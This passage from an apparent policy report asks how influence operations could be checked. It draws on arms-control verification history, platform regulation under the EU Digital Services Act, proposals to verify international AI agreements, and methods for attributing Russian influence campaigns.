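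Governments can also pressure companies by threatening their ability to operate in a country. In 2020 Facebook agreed to remove more "anti-state" posts in Vietnam after state-owned telecoms firms had taken its local servers offline and severely slowed the service, people at the company told Reuters. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' Russian staff. In both cases the government used legal powers against critics and presented this as enforcing the law. A new power to order the removal of "foreign influence" would give these governments another way to suppress criticism.

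A government can also target a foreign regulator to protect a company. In August 2026 the United States asked to join X's side in the appeal against the EU fine (Crofts, 2026, *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*). A month later the Justice Department declared that it would not tolerate the Commission overstepping its powers to control American companies (Noovo Info, 2026, *L'Europe est «prête à défendre» son amende contre X, contestée par Washington*). Intervening in court is a legitimate way to make that argument, but other steps were harder to defend. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four campaigners, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, from entering the United States. A national regulator in a small country would find it harder than the Commission to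 withstand such treatment.

| Defence | What it achieves | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Public log of government requests | Shows which body asked for what and whether the company agreed | Ask by telephone, or attach a secrecy order |
| Independent audit | Compares the log with the company's internal records | Press for a friendly auditor or narrow the access |
| Duty that no official can waive | Gives the company a legal reason to refuse | Amend the law, or threaten the company over something else |
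| Copies of records held in several countries | Keeps evidence out of one government's reach | Forbid the transfer on security or privacy grounds |

Under the DSA, platforms must send the Commission their reasons for each decision to restrict content, and the Commission publishes them in a searchable database. The database excludes removals that follow a formal order from a national authority. These appear only as totals in the platforms' own reports, so a critic could see that a government issued 300 orders but not what they were for. A better log of government requests would list each one, including informal ones, with the requesting body, the legal basis and the outcome. A judge could delay publication of an entry for a fixed period, but nobody could cancel it.

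Logs depend on the company's honesty, so they need an audit, and the auditor needs access to the staff who take officials' calls. A regulator should pick the auditor from an approved list and charge the platform, which would fix a weakness in the DSA's system, where platforms hire their own auditors. The duty that no official can waive matters most to the company itself. If a minister calls about a label on the ministry's video, the platform's lawyer can answer that removing it would be an offence. That answer will not stop a determined autocrat, and in a country without independent courts only the copies abroad would still work. Elsewhere, it makes quiet requests riskier for officials, and these are the requests democracies are most likely to make.

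### The free-speech objection

American critics call the DSA a censorship law. ADF International, a legal campaign group that supports X's appeal, uses the phrase in the title of *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). Tech Digest reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and other senior officials attacked the fine, and that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, denied it had anything to do with censorship.

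Virkkunen has the better argument on the X decision, since the breaches concerned a badge, an archive and data access. The critics have a more serious case against the rest of the Act. A platform can be fined 6% of turnover for failing to reduce a vaguely defined risk to "civic discourse" but faces no comparable penalty for removing too many posts, so it has a strong incentive to remove lawful ones. The House Judiciary Committee (2025), in a report by its Republican majority, adds that regulators certify the arbitrators who hear users' appeals, which gives the arbitrators a reason to please them. It also cites a letter in which Breton reminded Elon Musk of X's duties on harmful content, sent in August 2024 on the day of Musk's live interview with Donald Trump. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, but a platform that receives such a letter cannot know in advance whether the Commission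 will do the same.

The committee also relies on some weaker evidence. It quotes Breton as confirming that the Act authorises "temporary shutdowns" and cites an article by the digital rights group Access Now with the headline that there will be no internet shutdowns under the DSA. The Act lets a court suspend access to a single service, but only for a persistent breach that causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening life or safety.

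Supporters reply that the Act requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they reduce risks, and gives users reasons for each removal and a right to appeal. These protections are real, but they take effect after a post is removed, so a successful appeal in the last days of an election campaign may come too late to matter. A later government could also use the Act's powers against its own critics, as with foreign-agent laws.

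A US court ruling points to a distinction that drafters elsewhere could use. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The AI Transparency Act requires much less. Platforms have to read and display data already in the file, without deciding whether the content is deceptive. The law may still be challenged, but it would be of little use to a censor.

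The duties least open to abuse are those a regulator can enforce without judging whether a post is true, such as preserving records, opening archives, keeping signatures in place and logging official requests. A general duty to reduce risks to public debate should have a narrower trigger, such as evidence that a network of accounts is coordinating under false identities. The remedy should start with exposing or limiting the network rather than deleting opinions. Under such a rule, TikTok would have had to look for fake accounts boosting Georgescu without restricting Romanians who liked what he said. False stories spread by real people would stay up.

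## What arms control shows about checking states

A regulator can make a platform show an auditor its log of government requests, but no one has similar power over a rival state's intelligence service. A limit on influence operations therefore has to rest on evidence that the accused state either cannot hide or has agreed in advance to hand over. Arms control negotiators have worked on this problem since the late 1950s, though the weapons they dealt with were easier to find than fake accounts, and a missed violation could do a country far more harm.

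### From declaration to judgement

Verification usually has four steps. A state declares what it has, such as 30 missiles at a certain base. Other states monitor the base from outside with satellites, radar and intercepted signals, which treaties call "national technical means". Inspectors may then visit the base and count the missiles. Finally, someone judges whether the evidence shows that the state has complied.

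Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, calls this judgement political because the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt and the treaty may not make clear whether an activity is allowed. Leaders have to decide whether a doubtful activity matters and whether they can accept the risk.

The wording of a treaty therefore matters as much as the satellites used to check compliance. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 each but did not define which warheads counted. Each government declared its own figure, and neither could check the other's. A pledge to refrain from "disinformation" would also leave each government to decide what counted. A pledge to digitally sign every ministry video would avoid this problem.

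Negotiators also write rules whose only purpose is to make checking easier. In the arms agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal weapons from them. SALT II, signed in 1979, banned encrypting missile test data when this would impede verification, but let the country running the test decide which data the ban covered. The START treaty of 1991 removed that discretion by banning encryption of the data and requiring the two sides to exchange tapes of it.

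### How much checking is enough

No treaty can guarantee that every violation will be detected. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and cancel out any advantage. Reagan's officials thought this standard too lax because the Soviet Union might break rules in ways that brought no military gain, and the United States would still look weak if it did nothing. They asked for "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might need a political response.

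Woolf finds that the two standards looked much alike once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate. In 1988 Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, testified on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He said he had high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States getting some sign of it. He credited the treaty's clear text as well as the inspections.

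The preface to Krass's 1985 study of verification for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that people who argue about verification are often really arguing about whether they want arms control at all. An opponent can always demand more certainty than any method provides. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) offers three tests that make this harder to do:

- Can the United States and its allies detect cheating better than a cheat can hide it?
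- Does the treaty meet their needs, given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation?
- Could they reverse the damage in time?

A promise to sign official videos passes all three. A promise to run no false accounts fails the first, and often the last.

Detecting a violation "in time to respond" can require much faster work for influence operations than for weapons. A few extra missiles seldom alter the military balance within a month, so a treaty can tolerate slow detection. The false video about James Talarico spread within a day, while Texans were already voting, and exposing it two weeks later would have helped few of them. But the invented journalists of Bogus Bylines placed articles for 15 months, and exposing them at any point would have protected later readers. An agreement could set a deadline of hours for content about a candidate close to a vote and accept months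 for everything else. It could define "significant" by the upper categories of the Breakout Scale, so that investigators do not spend time on accounts nobody reads.

### Four treaties and how states broke them

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

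In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention the whole time it was a party.

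States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that provided for declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. In 2022 Russia used the convention's existing complaints procedure to accuse the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia in the Security Council. Because the procedure had no means of establishing facts, Russia could use it to publicise an accusation without evidence.

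The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger checks. Each party declares its weapons and its relevant chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit the declared sites. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. No party demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years.

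Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. Its forces went on using chemical weapons. At first, OPCW investigators could establish that an attack had taken place but had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint team with the UN could identify those responsible, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year the convention's members voted to give the OPCW that task. Its Investigation and Identification Team has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force carried out several attacks, including the one in Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people, and it blamed Islamic State for another. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, compared with the 27 his government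 had declared.

The verification system therefore worked well for what Syria declared but poorly for what it hid. The team that identifies who was responsible for attacks had to start from the attacks themselves, using samples, munition fragments, flight records and witnesses. Investigators of influence operations also start from visible effects.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors visit the bases that had held them. Each side also kept a permanent monitoring post outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. The United States announced the violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

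The inspectors' departure probably does not explain Russia's cheating, because the inspections had covered sites linked to the old missiles. The monitoring post at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled ballistic missiles, would not have seen a cruise missile that a different company developed elsewhere. Russia also exploited an exception in the treaty that let the parties test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 to forbidden distances from a fixed launcher, then to shorter distances from a mobile one, so that each test looked lawful on its own. In 2019 Russia displayed a launch canister to show its good faith, but nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister.

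New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each from 2018. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the two sides checked this. They exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and every missile had a unique identifier. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that American satellites could follow it. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover as long as they could still be counted.

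Inspections paused during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The U.S. State Department (2023) reported that Russia had refused them since August 2022, although the United States had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since that June. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in return. The U.S. State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying at the end of 2024. With no inspectors in Russia, the United States relied on its own intelligence to estimate Russia's warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the department did not find large-scale activity above the limits but thought that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024.

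New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, without verification, and the United States did not reply. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, and *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) adds that they set no timetable. No treaty now gives Russia or the United States the right to inspect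 the other's strategic weapons.

| Treaty | Checks it provided | Best-known breach | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | None beyond consultation and complaints | Soviet weapons programme | Defectors, after about 15 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations, routine and challenge inspections | Syrian attacks and undeclared sites | Victims, samples, witnesses, then a team that named the attackers |
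| INF Treaty | Data exchange, on-site inspection until 2001 | Russian cruise missile | National intelligence, after several years |
| New START | Data exchange, notifications, 18 inspections a year | Russia refused inspections, then stopped sending data | The refusal was visible at once; a possible small excess of warheads through national intelligence |

Routine visits to declared sites did not expose any of the main breaches. The visits can still be useful, because a state that expects an inspector will usually cheat somewhere else, and deterred violations do not appear in such a table. Russia was able to stop New START inspections and data exchange when relations soured, but American satellites kept operating. Checks on influence operations likewise need at least one source of evidence that the checked state cannot shut off.

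### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Rival states rarely agree to arms control, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspections can reveal military vulnerabilities as well as cheating. An inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it gives the inspecting side a dangerous military advantage. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, the governments arm instead.

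Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a deal without inspections holds if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit the cheater loses if the deal collapses, *G* is what it gains from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected punishment and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The chance of success counts towards the expected punishment because the model assumes everybody notices a finished weapon.

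Suppose that *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The temptation is then 3, and the deal holds if *τ* is at least 22%. If spies and satellites can reach 22%, no inspections are needed. If they reach only 5%, the watching state needs inspectors, and what the inspectors might reveal becomes the obstacle.

Coe and Vaynman trace this obstacle through three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it no longer had the weapons, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure of Germany's inferiority, while Britain feared they would expose its own weaknesses. The great powers still limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

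Other scholars offer rival explanations, blaming domestic politics or a wish for nuclear superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block treaties mainly because each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks, and that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. Under New START, the two sides went to some trouble to cover warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing more, which supports this view.

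#### Applied to influence operations

The model needs two changes for an influence operation. First, with AI, an attempt takes almost no resources. Second, a successful operation is not obvious, as a new missile is, so success alone no longer triggers punishment, which now depends entirely on detection. The left-hand side becomes *τS*.

| Invented case | Chance of detection needed in each period |
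|---|---|
| The weapons programme above | 22% |
| The same, but trying costs nothing | 33% |
| Trying costs nothing and success stays secret | 40% |
| As in the row above, but the gain is half as large | 20% |

The last row matters because many documented campaigns achieved little. If governments came to believe this of their own campaigns, a weaker check would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. But cheaper tools make a stronger check necessary, and governments probably overrate their operations, judging by the inflated reports that Dark Clark's staff sent to their superiors.

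Inspections could raise the chance of detecting violations. But to confirm that no officer runs a false account, inspectors would need to see an intelligence service's servers, payroll and contracts, which would also reveal real agents, sources and operations that the agreement allows. Honest and dishonest services alike would refuse this access, so a refusal would not show whether a service was complying.

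The trade-off almost disappears for official speech. Checking the signature on a ministry's video reveals only that the ministry signed it.

### Telling forbidden uses from ordinary ones

Research on dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses, starts with the technology rather than the inspector and considers two properties. The first is whether outsiders can tell military use from civilian use. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors who examine a widely used technology also learn about the activities around it.

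| | Few uses | Woven through the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Intercontinental missiles from the 1970s: limits with modest checking | Battleships in 1922: limits, with no inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets over time. A 1964 attempt to freeze missile numbers failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections that the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos and space rockets did not, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons once a spacecraft could dock with another to repair or wreck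 it, and talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. The American government concluded in 1984 that it could not verify a full ban and that inspections would disclose too much about its own systems.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception in the bottom right-hand cell, and its history suggests why the others have no treaty. Uranium enrichment is just as hard to interpret from outside, but nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, so states admit inspectors without exposing much else.

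Influence operations belong in the same category as cyber weapons. Their operators use chatbots, X accounts, payment firms and websites, as do advertisers, charities and teenagers. The Burke Institute looked like a think tank because it used the tools of a think tank. The conduct is forbidden because its sponsor is hidden, and inspecting the tools would not reveal the sponsor. Inspecting chatbots and social media would also intrude on almost every private conversation, so it would be dangerous even if a state offered to accept it.

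The same research suggests that a treaty could avoid this problem by regulating behaviour instead of possession. It could forbid a government to pose as another country's citizens without limiting who owns language models. Nobody can detect a violation until the operation is under way, but this is less serious for an influence campaign than for a missile, since most campaigns need weeks or months to find an audience. The delay is still a serious problem when a fake is released two days before a vote.

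### Sampling sites and sampling people

Inspectors cannot visit everything, so they sample. Suppose a country declares 100 sites and breaks the rules at five of them, and inspectors pick 20 at random. They miss the first violating site if it is among the 80 they leave out. If so, 79 of the remaining 99 places are still outside the sample, and so on. The chance of missing all five is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

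so the chance of catching at least one is about 68%. If the violations stay where they are and the inspectors draw a new sample each year, the odds improve quickly.

| Violating sites among 100 | Caught in one round of 20 inspections | Caught within three yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 49% |
| 2 | 36% | 74% |
| 5 | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |

Inspectors would have to visit 45 sites to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one of five violations in a single round. Modest sampling can still deter a government that needs to keep its violations secret for three years, because with five sites in violation it has only a 3% chance of doing so.

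All of this assumes that the declared list is complete. If the five violating sites are not among the 100 that the country declared, inspectors can visit every declared site without any chance of catching a violation. Syria could open all its declared sites while hiding others. Hidden personas are even harder to inspect, because no state will declare them and nobody knows how many there are.

An investigator could instead sample accounts at random from the whole platform. Suppose a foreign service runs 1,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts. A random sample of 20,000 would contain 0.2 of the service's accounts on average, and would have an 18% chance of containing any. Good personas are also harder to recognise than missile silos, because they look like real people. If the investigator recognises only half of the personas in the sample, the chance of finding one falls to about 10%. If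 the investigator also wrongly suspects 1% of genuine users, the sample produces 200 false suspects. A 95% chance of finding at least one persona would require examining about 600,000 accounts, and would produce some 6,000 false suspects whose speech a government might then want to restrict.

Finding nothing in a sample of declared sites is evidence of compliance. An investigator who finds no personas in a sample learns hardly anything, because the true number might be zero or 1,000 and the result mostly reflects how little the investigator looked at.

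People who hunt for covert networks start with a lead, such as one suspicious video, and look for accounts that share its timing, wording or servers. The bots that reportedly pushed the Talarico video in unison left this kind of pattern, which can expose a whole network from a single account. But this method finds careless operators first, and because it does not sample at random, nobody can calculate a compliance rate from its results.

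### What carries over

Three parts of arms control still apply, provided that drafters fit them to conduct that outsiders can see.

#### Declaring official channels

A government can declare the websites, accounts, broadcasters and contractors through which it addresses foreign audiences, and promise to use no others. Some arms treaties similarly require all restricted weapons to stay at named places, so a missile found anywhere else is a breach whatever its purpose. Likewise, an undeclared account that investigators trace to a ministry would be a breach even if every post on it were true. In the Philippine case, investigators could have shown that the Pentagon had broken such a rule without arguing over vaccines.

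The declaration has to cover proxies. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the United States learned only in 1990 that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. None of the three was a party to the treaty, so it was disputed whether the Soviet Union had broken it. The same dispute could arise over a firm that a ministry pays to run accounts, unless the text makes states responsible for those they pay or direct.

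Sampling works on declared channels, and outsiders can do it without anyone's permission. If a ministry publishes 1,000 videos a year and leaves the signature off 50, a random check of 60 will find at least one unsigned video about 95% of the time. Since software can check signatures, an outsider might as well check all 1,000. These checks don't detect covert work, but a ministry with a perfect score will almost certainly advertise that score.

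#### Monitoring from outside

Platforms, AI companies, universities, journalists and foreign governments already watch influence operations from outside, much as states use satellites to watch missile bases. Their access depends on laws and goodwill. Rules for AI could include a clause modeled on the arms control promise not to interfere with satellites, in which governments agree not to block researchers, prosecute them for collecting public posts, or refuse them entry because of their findings. The visa bans that the United States imposed on critics of platforms in December 2025 would probably have tested such a clause.

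The Federation of American Scientists expects inspectors to be politically impossible in nuclear agreements for some time. It describes "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use their own or commercial satellites to monitor each other's launchers and bombers. A government could similarly help others monitor its online activity by keeping a public, searchable archive of everything its declared channels post, including what it later deletes. The archive should be complete, because a clause that let each government decide which posts are relevant would fail, as a similar clause in SALT II did.

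#### Challenges

A challenge procedure lets one party put a specific suspicion to another and requires an answer. The chemical weapons version has gone unused, perhaps because a government that demands an inspection makes a public accusation, reveals something about its sources and risks finding nothing. A simpler procedure would suit influence operations better. One government would send evidence about named accounts to a contact point in another, and that second government would have to say within a few days whether it, or anyone it pays, runs them. A false denial would itself be a breach, and any failure to answer would be recorded publicly.

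States would abuse challenges too, so the accuser should have to attach evidence that independent experts can examine, and a panel should be able to reject a frivolous request, as the OPCW's council can. Otherwise a government could tie up its critics with complaints about every opposition newspaper abroad. It is harder to decide what a state should do once a challenge exposes a violation. Ifft, writing about North Korea, Iraq and Iran, thinks responses to violations have probably been the weakest part of verification.

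### Why AI development is easier to check

Some researchers who want governments to agree on limits for developing the most powerful AI models have worked out how states could check compliance, in much more detail than anyone has for influence operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of specialised chips for several months. It divides the problem much as arms controllers do. Inspectors would verify that owners have accurately declared how they use their chips, and then that there is no undeclared use.

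Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do, devices on the cables could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could compare a data centre's power use with the work it reports. The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but the technical layers will probably stay open to evasion until engineers solve a list of problems. Many of the devices had not been built or stress-tested.

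Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory, install cameras where they end up and check that none disappear. They acknowledge that developers are learning to spread training across many small sites, so inspectors would have to monitor even small ones, and that governments may refuse the access that monitoring requires. They argue that where advanced verification technology is missing, inspectors with physical access can often do the job instead.

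By comparison, influence operations need very little hardware. An operator generating 100,000 short posts a day at 50 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) needs 5 million tokens, which a single chip producing 1,000 tokens a second would finish in about an hour and a half. A limit that begins at thousands of chips would not cover this operation. Inspectors might be able to account for every advanced chip in a country, but an influence service needs only one, or a subscription to somebody else's.

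Research on dual-use technology is more pessimistic, even about military AI, because the software looks the same for soldiers and civilians and both use it everywhere. Baker and colleagues think engineers may be able to weaken this argument by building devices that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else, as the covers on New START's warheads did. Their view would be much more plausible if such a device survived a determined attack by an intelligence service. These devices would not help with personas, because the problem there is finding out who gives the orders.

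Whistleblowers are the exception because they do not depend on chips. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and close to ready, though their effect depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A covert campaign with hundreds of contractors has many potential witnesses. Pasechnik exposed far more of the Soviet germ programme than outside monitoring had, and outsiders know what GoLaxy offered its clients only because of leaked papers. States checking on one another could offer asylum, money and safe channels to people who leave firms like GoLaxy, though an intelligence service can also send a false defector with forged files.

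### Attacks on the inspectors

Public trust in a finding depends on trust in whoever made it, so a violator that cannot hide the evidence can try to discredit the verifier. The Russian campaign against the OPCW in 2018 is the fullest example. It began while the organisation was handling both the nerve agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer, in England in March and the chemical attack on Douma in April.

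On 14 April Sergey Lavrov announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent that he linked to NATO countries, in the samples from the Skripal case. The claim was partly true, but it drew on a safeguard meant to make the results more reliable. The OPCW had sent its laboratories a control sample that deliberately contained a chemical related to BZ, to test the quality of their work. The control had nothing to do with the poisoning, as the organisation explained four days later.

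In the Douma case, Russia's defence ministry claimed that rescue workers had staged the attack with British help. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus on 14 April but did not enter the first site until a week later. Russian and Syrian forces controlled the area in the meantime, so the delay endangered the evidence and gave doubters a reason to question the inspectors' findings. On 26 April Russia brought Syrians to The Hague to say that no chemical attack had taken place. Meanwhile, Dutch intelligence had caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch government made this public in October.

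In 2019 someone leaked internal documents in which a former OPCW employee questioned the official account of how gas cylinders had reached the buildings in Douma, and Russia took up his case at the UN. An OPCW inquiry concluded that he and another dissenter had not seen all the evidence. Some of their defenders were sincere, and an organisation that investigates states must expect its own staff to disagree. The attribution team revisited the staging theory and tested it alongside others before blaming the Syrian air force in January 2023, almost five years after the attack.

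Gamberini (2021), in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment Part I*, argues that disinformation threatens a treaty at every stage, from negotiation to verification, because each stage needs some trust. In her view, mistrust can lead to detailed rules and strong inspections, but complete distrust makes agreement impossible. She asks whether the United States can negotiate with a government that seems willing to verify one treaty while undermining others.

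The danger is greater for influence operations, because the accused state is expert in this kind of attack. A body that checks for covert campaigns should expect forged documents that appear to have leaked from its own offices. It can prepare by publishing its methods before it has a case, including its controls and decoys, so that nobody can later present them as a discovery. Two laboratories in different countries should be able to reach the finding independently from the same preserved files. Staff who disagree need a place to publish their reasons next to the majority's, which makes a leak much less useful. The body should also issue a short finding within days, marked as provisional. In April 2018, the OPCW's cautious silence left Lavrov's explanation as the only one available for four days.

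## Proving which state is responsible and choosing a response

Attribution can stop short of naming a government. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of precision. At the first, investigators know only which country the operators worked from. At the second, they know the organisation but not whether its government approved. At the third, they can show that the organisation acted for the government, for example through a contract. At the fourth, they can name the people who did the work and the officials who gave the orders.

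OpenAI traced Dark Clark only as far as a country. Investigators' most precise attribution is to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm behind the Doppelganger campaign, but the firm was still running operations in 2026. A rule therefore needs a way to prove who is responsible and a response that has consequences for the responsible government.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can usually support alone |
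|---|---|---|
| Technical traces, such as web addresses and logins | Registrars, hosting firms and above all platforms; outsiders see part of it | High confidence that two sites share an operator, but rarely which state |
| Behaviour, such as accounts posting in unison | Platforms, and anyone who saved the posts in time | Moderate to high confidence that the accounts work together |
| Content, such as themes, language and timing | Everyone | Low confidence about the state |
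| Money | Banks, payment firms, advertising sellers, police | High confidence about who paid, if the trail reaches the real payer |
| Leaked documents | Journalists, then the public | High confidence about plans and orders if the files are genuine, but little about results |
| Secret intelligence | Governments | Sometimes high confidence about who gave the order, but outsiders cannot check it |

Technical traces vary greatly in value as evidence. Smith and colleagues examined fondfbr.ru, the website of a foundation that Yevgeny Prigozhin set up, which published a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. A "private person" had registered the address, about 1,700 other sites shared its server, and the site renewed its security certificate every 90 days through a free service. Smith and colleagues concede that many innocent sites have the same traits. The renewals are the weakest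 evidence, because the service gave everyone 90-day certificates.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, looked for sites that helped the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik get round the EU's 2022 ban. It found that some new sites used RT's own name servers, and some sent their traffic data to the same Google Analytics account as known RT sites. The institute counted a site only if it matched on at least two technical indicators.

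A clue is stronger evidence when it is rarer among innocent sites. Suppose, for illustration, that a suspicious site has a 1% chance of belonging to a hostile network. A feature found on 90% of the network's sites and 45% of innocent ones raises that chance to about 2%. A shared analytics account found on 50% of the network's sites and 0.1% of innocent ones would instead raise it from 1% to about 83%.

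Financial evidence is often the strongest, according to Smith and colleagues, but it is also the hardest to get, because payment firms and police hold most of it. Content is the weakest evidence, since several countries often want the same thing. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) warns that some states also design campaigns to look like another country's work.

Several reports that name the same state may all rest on the same evidence. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Nineteen made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's and ten added evidence to another organisation's finding. Most of the attributions ultimately relied on private data that platforms had not shared with independent researchers. The findings of the three teams that tied the Talarico video to Storm-1516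 support each other only to the extent that the teams used different evidence.

Terms for confidence also cause confusion. Microsoft follows the American intelligence agencies, for whom "high confidence" means that the information is good enough for a solid judgement, which may still be wrong. The term describes the quality of the evidence, whereas Britain's official yardstick expresses probability, so "highly likely" means 80–90%. Smith and colleagues place several scales on a single range from 0 to 100, where a score of 60 counts as "high confidence" in Microsoft's column. A regulator who read that score as a probability would accept a 40% chance of accusing the wrong party. A rule should require separate statements of how likely the finding is and how good the evidence is.

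### Contractors, proxies and false flags

When a government hires a contractor to run an influence operation, the evidence leads first to a private company. Shekhovtsov's *The Kremlin's New Contractors* reports that Prigozhin's businesses won state catering contracts worth hundreds of billions of roubles from 2014, but a contract to feed schools is not evidence of who paid for fake accounts. SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, came from regional election campaigns and also held government contracts. Such links are now harder to trace because Russian political consultants seem to get "closed contracts" for their online work, according to Cardiff University's *Little Grey Men* (2024).

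Smith and colleagues adapt Jason Healey's cyberattack scale, which has ten degrees of state responsibility. In a "state-shaped" operation, outsiders are in charge and officials help informally. In a "state-coordinated" one, the government supplies technical or tactical help, and in a "state-ordered" one it directs a proxy. At the top of the scale, the government's own staff run the operation. A state-shaped operation might justify a diplomatic protest, while one fully integrated into the government would justify sanctions or legal action.

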